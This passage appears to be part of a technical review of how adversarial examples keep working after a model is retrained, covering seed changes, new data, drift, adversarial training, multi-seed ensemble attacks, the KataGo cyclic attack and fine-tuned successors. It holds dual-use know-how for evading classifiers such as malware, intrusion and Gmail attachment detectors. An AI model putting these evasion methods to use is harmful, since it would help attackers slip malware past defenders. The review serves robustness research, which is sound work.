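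The error counts only partly support Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that one-step attacks are best for an attacker who cannot see the target. They suggested that iterated attacks overfit the source's weights. But the iterated attack caused as many errors on the other copy as the one-step attack did, and its transfer rate is lower because it fooled more images on the source. The one-step attack did cause more errors when an error means that the correct class is not among the model's five highest scores. It caused such errors on 28% to 29% of images on the other copy, against 17% to 19% for the iterated attack.

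Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels increased the number of images that fooled the source model by less than 1%, but it increased the number that also fooled the other copy by more than 20%. An attacker who uses the smallest budget that works on the current version therefore makes the attack considerably less likely to work on the next one.

Changing the model's design as well as its seed reduced the attack's success surprisingly little further. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a version with a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers). Attacks from the first copy worked on it about as often as on the reseeded copy, with success rates of 58% for the one-step attack and 45% for the iterated attack. On Inception v4, a later design, the rates were 47% and 33%. For the one-step attack, the new seed lowered the success rate by 44 percentage points, and switching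 to Inception v4 lowered it by another 9.

Mądry and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two attacks on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, one-step examples from a reseeded copy reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 32.9%, while seven-step PGD examples reduced it to 6.6%. The two studies differ in dataset, budget, architecture and step size, so neither ranking can safely be generalized.

### Copies with adversarial training

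Mądry and colleagues also measured the angle between the input gradients of two copies of a network trained on MNIST from different starting weights. The two copies' gradients at the same test image were somewhat correlated. As a baseline, one network's gradients at unrelated pairs of images were as uncorrelated as random directions. After adversarial training with one-step attacks, the correlation between the copies became much weaker, and the second copy classified more of the transferred examples correctly.

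The same change appeared in the loss along the path from a clean image to its adversarial version. With ordinary training, the second copy's loss began to rise soon after the first copy's, but with adversarial training it began later and rose less.

On CIFAR-10, they repeated the test with networks trained on PGD examples. The table shows their accuracy figures as errors, and the last column subtracts clean errors from both counts.

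| Network, budget 8/255 | Clean errors | Direct PGD attack | PGD attack from another seed | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 7.3% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 94% |
| Wider ResNet, ordinary training | 4.8% | 95.9% | 100% | over 100% |
| ResNet, PGD training | 20.6% | 52.9% | 42.3% | 67% |
| Wider ResNet, PGD training | 12.7% | 50.0% | 35.8% | 62% |

Mądry and colleagues concluded that adversarial training reduces transfer. It cut the error rate under attacks made on the other seed's network from over 93% to about 40%. Most of that drop occurred because adversarially trained networks are harder to fool with any attack, including a direct one. The rest is a real loss of transfer, because the transferred attack kept about 94% of the direct attack's success before adversarial training and roughly two thirds after.

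On the wider ResNet with ordinary training, the transferred attack unusually did more damage than the direct one, evidently because seven steps were too few to find the worst input on that network. The strength of the direct attack also matters for robust networks. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), a direct 40-step attack caused 6.8% errors, and a direct attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts caused 10.7%. The same two attacks computed on a network trained with another seed caused 4.0% and 4.3%. After subtracting the 1.2% of clean errors, retained success is 50% for the weaker attack and 33% for the stronger one. The additional errors found by the stronger attack were almost entirely specific to the network it was computed on.

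More recent work seems to point the other way. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers with ordinary training shared almost no sensitive input regions, while adversarially trained ones consistently shared them, even across architectures. Attacks also kept more of their success between adversarially trained models, where plain PGD transferred about as well as an attack other researchers had designed to transfer.

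The two results are compatible because the studies compared different sets of models. Mądry and colleagues compared copies of a single design at 8/255, where ordinary copies share nearly all the weaknesses an attack exploits. Wang and colleagues compared different designs, mostly at 4/255, where ordinary models share few of them. Few stored examples are therefore likely to work on an adversarially trained model after it is retrained with a new seed, mainly because few work on any version. The new seed probably won't stop most of those that do.

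### Ninety pairs of seeds

Testing one pair of copies doesn't show how much the result depends on chance. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each network with different seeds and tested all 90 ordered pairs. They counted only images that both copies classified correctly, and divided the number that fooled both copies by the number that fooled the source copy. The table gives the average ratio for 40-step PGD at 8/255, for each network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam.

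| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, Adam | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.9% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 83.0% | 49.1% | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| VGG11 | 58.6% | 51.8% | 66.4% | 57.7% |

(VGG11 is an older convolutional design. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network during training. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 in a hundred classes.)

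The standard deviation across pairs was never above 4.3 percentage points, and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it was about one point or less. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore report that initialization does not affect transfer, meaning that it makes little difference which new seed the owner draws. Switching to a new seed still eliminated between 2% and 51% of the attack's successes. The small spread also supports the expectation that success drops once and then stays level.

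The choice of training algorithm mattered far more than the choice of seed, but its effect depended on the network. Adam made copies of ResNet18 more alike than SGD did, but made copies of VGG11 with batch normalization much less alike. Attacks from an SGD-trained copy of VGG11 succeeded 83% of the time on another SGD copy and 62% of the time on an Adam copy.

Ravikumar and colleagues tested two attacks that search for the smallest possible change, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and only 1% to 16% of the examples transferred to models retrained with a new seed. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, κ, that controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the right one's before the search stops. Increasing κ from 0 to 30 raised transfer on CIFAR-10 from 3.9% to 82.9% for SGD-trained ResNet18 copies, but it also increased the average Euclidean length of the change from 0.18 to 0.99.

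With Adam, the same κ of 30 raised transfer only from 3.1% to 25.1%. The change to the image grew only from 0.14 to 0.27, probably because the Adam networks' scores rose more steeply and the search reached the required margin with a smaller change. A stored example that fools the old version with high confidence may still fail on a retrained version if it lies close to the original image.

Targeted attacks lose more than untargeted ones, as Nakkiran's results for ResNet18 copies at 8/255 showed.

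### How correlations in the data affect transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks small enough to analyse exactly and traced how training data can push networks with different seeds towards similar weaknesses. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Pushing the input along one feature's direction therefore also changes other features, and an attacker can use this interference.

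Their network compresses the input into a short list of numbers, using a matrix Wₑ, and computes each class's score by multiplying that list by a vector w for the class. The best change δ for raising the score of class k above that of class j is then

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Rotating the network's hidden coordinates doesn't change δ, because the rotation cancels out as it did in Gupta and colleagues' pair of equivalent networks. Two networks trained with different seeds therefore share their best attacks if the angles between their class directions are the same, even if their hidden coordinates differ.

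Whether adversarial examples still work on a model retrained with a new seed depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of synthetic data and tested 45 pairs of seeds for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the true class of the altered input had not changed.

| Data | Transfer between seeds |
|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 5% |
| Evidence for certain pairs of classes appears together | 33% |
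| Evidence for neighbouring classes around a ring often appears together | 98% |

Both networks in a pair were trained on the same kind of data in all three conditions, so shared data alone did not guarantee transfer here either. When the inputs are independent, many arrangements of the class directions work equally well, and each seed leads to a different one. Strong correlations between inputs leave essentially one good arrangement, so networks trained from different seeds all learn it.

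Photographs are probably closer to the correlated case. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, from five seeds on each of four image datasets and measured the angles between the class directions in each network. The correlation between different seeds' angles ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and similar-looking classes such as cats and dogs had directions close together. Given that agreement, adversarial examples should transfer substantially between reseeded transformers, but the angles describe only the final layer and don't measure how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues also acknowledge that superposition is only one possible source of adversarial examples.

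Recent studies on newer architectures seldom isolate the effect of the seed. The learned attack in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* carried over well between ResNets, and 73% to 81% of the examples that fooled the source model also fooled four vision transformers. However, the models in each group differed in their training settings. The ResNets also gave the same wrong label as the source more often than the transformers did, so an attack can still cause an error in a successor model but produce a different wrong label.

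### A file-type classifier in Gmail

Gmail uses Magika, an open-source Google program that identifies file types, to route attachments to specialised malware scanners, so a misidentified attachment can go to a scanner meant for another kind of file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a team from Google and Google DeepMind reported that Gmail had been running the same weights as the public release, which gave every attacker white-box access. Retraining the model and keeping the new weights private would remove that access without changing anything else.

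Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The team tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types it could choose from at the time. They changed increasing numbers of bytes and measured the share of files that Magika misidentified. To stand in for retrained versions, they trained more models of the same architecture on 20 million files, with different starting weights and data orders.

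They describe those files as coming from a distribution similar to Magika's training data, so the comparison may include some change in data as well as seed.

With direct access, fewer than three changed bytes were enough for over half the files, five bytes for 90%, and ten for nearly all. An attack computed on a model with another seed succeeded on 35% of files with ten bytes changed. The team set this 35% against the 90% of the direct attack, which understates the loss because the direct attack needs only five bytes to reach 90%. With ten bytes for both attacks, retained success is a little over a third. Clean errors explain hardly any of what remains, since the classifier is right on about 99% of unaltered files. (The paper's headline figure of 13 bytes for 90% success comes from a harder direct-access test on seven common formats, in which the altered file had to remain valid.)

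A third is much less than the 49% to 98% that Ravikumar and colleagues measured with PGD on images. One likely reason is that an image attack can change every pixel a little and so combine many small effects that both copies share. The Magika attack changes only ten of 1,536 positions, less than 1%, so it has to choose the positions that matter most. Those could easily differ between two seeds even when both models have learned similar patterns for each file type. The small budget may also matter because ten bytes is not far above the minimum needed to fool the source model, and on images, attacks near the minimum transferred worst. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

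### Attacking several seeds together

An attacker who expects a model to be retrained with a new seed can train several copies with different seeds and look for one change that fools them all. The Magika team minimized the attack's average loss over the copies, then tested the result on a model outside the group. Even one additional copy improved transfer markedly. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of an attack computed directly on the target, and the attack needed fewer bytes to reach 50% and 90% success.

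The angle between gradients accounts for much of this. Suppose that the input gradients of any two seeds have the same cosine c, and that the attacker moves along the average of N such gradients after scaling them to equal length. The parts that belong to one copy partly cancel, while the shared part adds up. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a new copy is

c · √N / √(1 + (N − 1) · c)

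| Copies attacked (N) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Adding copies gives the largest proportional gain when the seeds have little in common. The cosine levels off at √c, below the value of 1 for a direct attack, because each copy's gradient has a component the others lack. Success rates can still come close to those of a direct attack, since the attack only has to push the input across the new model's decision boundary within the perturbation budget.

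*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) reaches a similar result without assuming anything about angles. It treats the attacker's models and the target as draws from one distribution of accurate models, which is a fair description of retraining with new seeds. The average loss over the attacker's N copies then estimates the expected loss over all the models the owner might have produced. The bound on the attack's transfer error tightens as N grows and as the copies depend less on each other. Copies that differ only in their seed share their data and architecture, so each one probably helps less than a model from a more varied set.

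*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that attack success on seven unseen image classifiers rose steadily with the number of source models, and that results from only a few source models varied widely depending on which were chosen. Because the source models differed in architecture, the rate of improvement may differ for copies of one model retrained with new seeds.

Plain averaging can also lose some of the benefit of using several copies, because the copy with the longest gradient can dominate the average and the attack then effectively targets that copy alone. When Ravikumar and colleagues averaged only the signs of the gradients, which gives every copy equal weight, success against groups of image classifiers rose by a factor of up to 1.56. They measured this on the models used to craft the attack, not on a later version held out from it.

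All of this helps only an attacker who prepares for the update. An attacker who only kept a file that fooled one old copy gets the single-source success rate, which for Magika at ten bytes was about a third of a fresh attack's. Preparing requires a full training run on a similar dataset for each extra copy, unless the owner publishes a freshly seeded model at each release, which gives the attacker those copies without any training. Researchers who design versions to resist earlier attacks therefore use new seeds as the baseline to improve on. The Magika team also tested changes to the architecture, training and input processing before Gmail adopted a different defence.

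## Retraining on fresh data

Model owners usually retrain because they have new training examples. These may be more examples of the same kind, examples collected after real-world conditions changed, or captured adversarial examples with correct labels. Adding more examples of the same kind usually leaves old adversarial examples partly effective. Training on captured adversarial examples stops most of them from working, but attackers can often make new ones with little effort. Researchers have rarely measured how retraining on data from changed conditions affects old adversarial examples.

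### More examples of the same kind

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST into two halves. They trained two small fully connected networks with different layer sizes, A and B, on the first half, and a third network, A′, with the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Each network mislabelled about 2% of clean test images. For each test image, the researchers searched for the smallest change that fooled one network, then tested the changed image on the other two. They repeated the test with each change enlarged from a typical 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

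| Attack computed on | Tried on | What the two networks share | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Training images | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Training images | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | A′ | Layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| A′ | A | Layer sizes | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | A′ | Neither | 5.1% | 22% |
| A′ | B | Neither | 8.2% | 50% |

The smallest attacks that fooled the source network almost never survived a change of training images, once we discount the 2% of images that would have been misclassified anyway. Enlarged attacks show the effect of the data more clearly. Between networks A and B, which were trained on the same half of the images, they carried over at least 96% of the time, even though A and B cannot have shared starting weights because their layers differ in size. Between networks trained on different halves, the rate fell to between 22% and 50%.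 Enlarged attacks always fooled the network they were computed on, so these rates also measure how much of their original success they retained. Random noise of the same size caused fewer than 3% errors, so the enlarged attacks did not work simply by spoiling the images.

In this experiment, sharing the exact training images mattered much more than sharing a design. But the experiment used only three small networks and an easy task.

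In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five models of each of several types on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. One-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 carried over between neural networks at least 49% of the time. They carried over more than 94% of the time between logistic regressions, which compute scores as weighted sums of the inputs, with no hidden layers. Transfer was weaker for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Because no two models had the same training images, the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from changing the images.

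The rate is high for logistic regression because, with two classes, the model's input gradient points along its weight vector at every input. An old attack therefore works as long as retraining gives a similar weight vector. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. A deep network has a different gradient at each input, and a new sample of data can change the network in many more ways.

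An update often keeps some of the old training data and adds to it. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that shared 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their training images, always using the same total number. They measured success as the fall in the target network's accuracy, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), attacks worked better the more images the two networks shared, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The correlation was only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.43, so attacks tended to work better when the networks shared fewer images.

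Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. It is hard to interpret because they also varied how many classes the two networks shared. Their perturbation budget of 0.3 is also more than nine times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, enough to damage an image for any classifier. They then changed the attack to hide randomly chosen classes of the source model at each step, so that it could not depend on a class the target lacked. With this attack, success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose steadily with the share of images the two networks had in common, so the mismatch in classes probably caused much of the irregularity, at least on those datasets.

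Attacks built on one model (the source) can carry over to another (the target) to some extent even when the two models share no training images or classes. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) reports an experiment with ImageNet models trained on separate sets of classes. The attacker aimed for one of the source's classes that resembled the class wanted from the target, such as trains for large vehicles. In that case, an attack on the source's internal features caused errors on 61% of images, averaged over six target models, and produced the wanted label on 45%. When the attacker used boats instead of trains, it still caused errors on 48% of images but produced the wanted label on only 6%. An attack on the source's output scores was much less effective, causing errors on 27% to 30% of images in these two cases and producing the wanted label on 8% or fewer.

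None of these experiments varied the amount of data while keeping the two training sets separate. This would be worth testing, because the variance argument of Demontis and colleagues implies that an attack should survive retraining on a separate set better when each set has ten million images than when each has 30,000.

### Data from a world that has changed

Malware, network traffic and spam change over the years, so a detector's newest training data differs in kind from its oldest. This is called concept drift. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) is the longest study of drift and attacks together. It covers Android apps from 2008 to 2020, run on both real phones and an emulator. The researchers trained random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and four kinds of neural network separately on two sets of features. The 166 static features record the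 permissions and other capabilities an app declares, and the 288 dynamic features count the system calls it makes while running.

A detector was trained and tested in three ways. In the same-year test, it was trained and tested on apps from one year. In the cross-year test, it was trained on one year and used on later years without updates. In the expanding-window test, it was retrained on all data up to a given year and used on later apps. The attack took one gradient step and changed four or five features on average. The last column shows how much accuracy under attack fell compared with the same-year test.

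| Apps and features | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Fall from same-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | Cross-year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 points |
| Emulator, static | Expanding window | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 points |
| Phone, static | Cross-year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 points |
| Phone, static | Expanding window | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 points |
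| Emulator, dynamic | Cross-year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 points |
| Emulator, dynamic | Expanding window | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 points |
| Phone, dynamic | Cross-year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 points |
| Phone, dynamic | Expanding window | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 points |

Without updates, the detectors' accuracy under attack fell further as the gap in years grew, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 depending on the apps and features. Retraining on all past data made up most of the fall for static features. For dynamic features, it made the fall worse and clean accuracy dropped by 9 to 14 points, perhaps because old apps taught the detectors patterns that no longer held.

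The study describes retraining as reducing attack success, but the attack success rate (the share of previously correct answers that the attack flipped) was higher with the expanding window in all four comparisons. The accuracy and attack success columns are also inconsistent with each other. A fall in accuracy from 80.7% to 49.8% means that the attack flipped at least 38% of correct answers, far above the reported 22.2%. The most likely explanation is that each column summarises many combinations of model and year separately.

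A more basic limit is that the researchers recomputed the attacks for every training set. They trained a new logistic regression on each one, attacked it, and tried the resulting attacks on the seven detectors. They never tested an attack made against a 2012 detector on a 2015 one. The study therefore measures how vulnerable detectors are to new attacks as the training data changes, but does not directly measure how long a fixed attack keeps working. The attacks also changed lists of features, with no guarantee that a working app could have those features.

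elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, came closer to a survival test, though over only three days. They retrained detectors of malicious network traffic daily, each time on a random sample of all the traffic collected so far. Attacks computed with one day's gradients were then used against that day's detector and the next two. None of the training data contained attacked examples. The table gives error rates for PGD.

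| Detector | No attack | Same day's detector | One update later | Two updates later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.3% | 25.0% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Convolutional network | 0.3% | 41.6% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.2% | 85.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first update removed most of the adversarial examples' effect on the neural networks. The second reduced it further for the convolutional network but not for the fully connected one. elShehaby and Matrawy did not compute a fresh attack on the later detectors, so it is unknown how well the old examples work compared with new ones.

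The support vector machine result is strange because linear models should share attacks more readily than networks, as the logistic regressions on MNIST did. Here the attack lost all its effect after one update, and the detector's scores returned exactly to their pre-attack values. A change in how each day's data was scaled or selected could have caused this, though the paper does not discuss it. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that frequent retraining makes a computed attack little better than random noise. They did not test random noise, however, and an error rate of 5% to 7% is well above the fully connected network's 0.3% without an attack.

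An attacker can also alter inputs without using any model. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) made such blind changes to real malicious traffic by padding packets with up to 100 random bytes. They tested the changes on 48 detectors, in one case over 8 days and in another over 4 years. The changes lowered detection rates under drift, but some made the traffic easier to detect. Like the perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues computed from class averages, blind changes should keep their effect after retraining on similar data.

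### Training on the captured attacks

A model's owner who catches an attack can label it correctly and add it to the next training set. The new model learns the right answer for that input and usually for similar ones. This works well against a fixed collection of attacks, but it changes the model only near the collected examples. If those attacks all push inputs in one direction, the new model may still be vulnerable to attacks that cross the decision boundary in other directions, and an attacker who computes gradients on the new model will find them.

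*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) describes MalGAN, a neural network trained to alter malware's features so that a detector classifies it as harmless. Detectors retrained on the altered samples caught all of them. Retraining MalGAN against the new detectors took much less time than the first training, and its new samples went undetected.

*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) repeated the test with five kinds of detector and three generators. After retraining on captured samples, every detector caught 100% of them. The table shows the share of samples the detectors caught after each generator was retrained against them.

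| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.3% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.9% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| AdaBoost | 0% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 100% | 43.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.7% | 11.1% | 87.3% |

A second round of attacks can fail. Mal-LSGAN never got past the retrained random forest or gradient boosting detectors, and MalGAN rarely got past the nearest neighbours detector. The 100% detection of captured samples would also be less impressive if the detectors were tested on the same samples they were trained on.

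*Robust Android Malware Detection System against Adversarial Attacks using Q-Learning* (2021) tested an attack program that learned by trial and error which features to change. Retraining a decision tree on the program's captured samples cut the attack's success rate from 55.5% to 24.5%. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) had already recommended repeating the process by computing new attacks on each retrained network and feeding them back into training.

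Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one collection of videos, FaceForensics++. They used these detectors' gradients to attack new test images, with a budget of 9/255. They then trained new detectors from scratch on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% attacked images, and tested them on the attacked test images. They also tried the attacks on images from a second collection, Celeb-DF, which none of the detectors had trained on. The table gives the share of attacked images that fooled a detector, averaged over three attacks.

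| Attacked images added to training | FaceForensics++, attack from same design | FaceForensics++, attack from other designs | Celeb-DF, attack from same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detectors) | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD images from the same design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% |
| PGD images from several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% |
| One-step images from the same design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% |

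On FaceForensics++, retraining with PGD images removed about three quarters of the old attacks' success without lowering accuracy on clean images. The test images were not in the training set, so the detectors had learned something general about the attack. Retraining from scratch would have caused some of the drop by itself, and Serrano and colleagues did not include a copy retrained without attacked images. That share was probably small, because attacks made against detectors of entirely different designs still fooled the original detectors 68.7% of the time (second column).

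The protection did not extend to Celeb-DF, where the old attacks worked slightly better on the new detectors than on the original ones. Attack success rates on Celeb-DF are inflated because the original detectors were much less accurate on its clean images than on clean FaceForensics++ images. Even so, training on attacked examples from one dataset evidently did little to protect the detectors against attacks on another.

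### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The fullest record of a model repeatedly retrained against a known attack comes from the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It learns mainly by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search of possible continuations, whose size is counted in visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that wins with the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Amateurs can beat this opponent. Unlike an altered image, the attack is a way of playing and has no perturbation budget. The attackers could run KataGo's network but could not compute gradients through it.

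KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the defended program never lost to the original opponent. They then trained new opponents, mostly by continuing to train old ones against the latest version.

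| KataGo version | Opponent | KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 visits | 97% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic attack, retrained | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic attack, retrained again | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack, retrained again | 65,536 visits | 56% |

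The gift attack exploits a different mistake: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture under the rules. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but a cyclic opponent that was trained further still won most of its games against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues report that in one case retraining the original opponent raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.

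The researchers then ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest opponent, which supplied 18% of its practice games, and then training the opponent against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the opponent it trained against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The final KataGo beat all the earlier opponents, but the newest opponent still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate opponent, which had never seen the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make KataGo harder to attack when it searched more.

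All the opponents in these nine rounds used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and of the stones inside it. Human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle the variants it met without learning what they had in common, so training on captured attacks protected it against those attacks but not against cyclic attacks in general.

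In these contests, opponents usually beat versions of KataGo older than themselves and lost to newer ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's lasting resistance to a training window large enough to hold games from all the earlier rounds.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program from scratch, using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. It learned only from games against itself, so it shared no weights or game records with KataGo. The original cyclic opponent won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the opponent won 78% at 65,536 visits. They suspect that learning only from self-play causes the weakness. If so, the training method made the new program vulnerable even though the original attack rarely worked on it.

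Finding new attacks took far more computing power than blocking known ones, with the nine rounds of attack using 18 times as much as the nine rounds of defence. The attacks still used little computing power compared with KataGo's total training, and an attacker needs only one successful attack.

### When the captured attacks drop out of the training data

The protection from retraining lasts only as long as later training preserves it. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack" on detectors updated only with the newest samples. These detectors gradually forget older malware, so an attacker can get past them by reusing an old file, possibly with slight changes. *MalCL* (2025) considers the same threat and predicts that evasion becomes more likely as time passes since the detector's original training. An old input can therefore regain its effect after several updates, whereas a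 half-life assumes that the effect only declines.

Updates on clean data can also undo a defence against newly computed attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors through three years of drift. Detectors trained on adversarial examples let only 0.1% of white-box attacks through, but they grew less accurate as malware changed. Updating them with selected new samples restored their accuracy but raised attack success to 19.4%. When the updates included both clean and adversarial samples, attack success stayed at 0.6%, and the detectors coped with drift almost as well as those updated on clean samples alone.

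## Successors fine-tuned from the same base model

Owners of large models usually take a pretrained model, often one that anyone can download, and fine-tune it on their own data. When new data arrives, they may fine-tune the same base again, so successive versions share their starting weights. An attacker who downloads the base then has white-box access to a model closely related to every version fine-tuned from it, including future ones.

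### How little fine-tuning changes

In full fine-tuning, the owner puts a new output layer on the base, because the new task usually has different classes, and trains every weight. Other methods reduce computation by freezing the base and training small additions to it. LoRA adds a correction to the weight matrices in a transformer's attention blocks. It builds this correction from much narrower matrices, which have few parameters to train. AdaptFormer attaches small modules in parallel with the fully connected layers. Training only the new output layer takes the least computation.

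Even full fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than training from scratch does. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020) fine-tuned networks from one ImageNet base on four new image datasets and trained others on the same datasets from random weights. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the weights of two networks.

| New images | Base and a fine-tuned copy | Two fine-tuned copies | Two networks trained from scratch |
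|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 195 | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 |

On all but the X-rays, networks trained from scratch ended up roughly four times as far apart as fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned copies also moved in partly the same direction because of their shared data. If the two photograph copies had moved from the base in unrelated directions, they would be about 233 apart (165 × √2), not 193. Assuming both copies moved equally far, the cosine between their movements is 0.31 for photographs, 0.36 for clip art, 0.37 for drawings and 0.64 for X-rays.

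Fine-tuning and training from scratch differ even more in how similar the resulting networks' hidden representations are. On a similarity index from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent), the early layers of two fine-tuned X-ray networks scored 0.82, against 0.01 for two networks trained from scratch. In the last block of layers, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, so fine-tuning changes the later layers most. Fine-tuned networks also tended to make the same mistakes.

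Neyshabur and colleagues then tested whether two finished networks lie in the same loss basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low throughout. They mixed the two sets of weights,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂

and measured accuracy as λ went from 0 to 1. Between two fine-tuned networks accuracy stayed high all the way. Between two networks trained from scratch it collapsed in the middle, even when both had started from the same random weights. Identical starting weights are therefore not enough to keep two models together. The start has to be a trained model that already sits in a basin.

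This 2020 result concerned image classifiers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that two language models fine-tuned from the same base can settle in different basins, out of a small set. According to *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), weights stay closer to the base when the new dataset resembles the pretraining dataset.

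### What this predicts for an old attack

A shared basin describes how the loss on ordinary inputs changes with the weights. An attack depends on how the loss changes with the input, so the link between them needs an argument. Let g₀ be the input gradient of the base with a suitable output layer attached, and write the gradients of two fine-tuned versions as

g₁ = g₀ + d₁ and g₂ = g₀ + d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the changes that fine-tuning makes. Suppose each change is r times as long as g₀ and perpendicular to it, and let ρ be the cosine between d₁ and d₂. Then

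cosine between the base and a version = 1 / √(1 + r²)

cosine between two versions = (1 + ρ · r²) / (1 + r²)

For two versions tuned on unrelated data, ρ is about zero. The last column of the table uses a ρ of 0.35, taken from the weight movements above, only as an illustration.

| Size of the change (r) | Base and a version | Two versions, unrelated data | Two versions, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
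| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

After light fine-tuning, old attacks should work almost as well as before, whatever the training data. If the owner changes the data with each version, attacks built on the public base model should transfer better than attacks built on the previous version. As r grows, the cosine between two versions' gradients tends to ρ, so after heavy fine-tuning the gradients stay aligned only if the versions share data.

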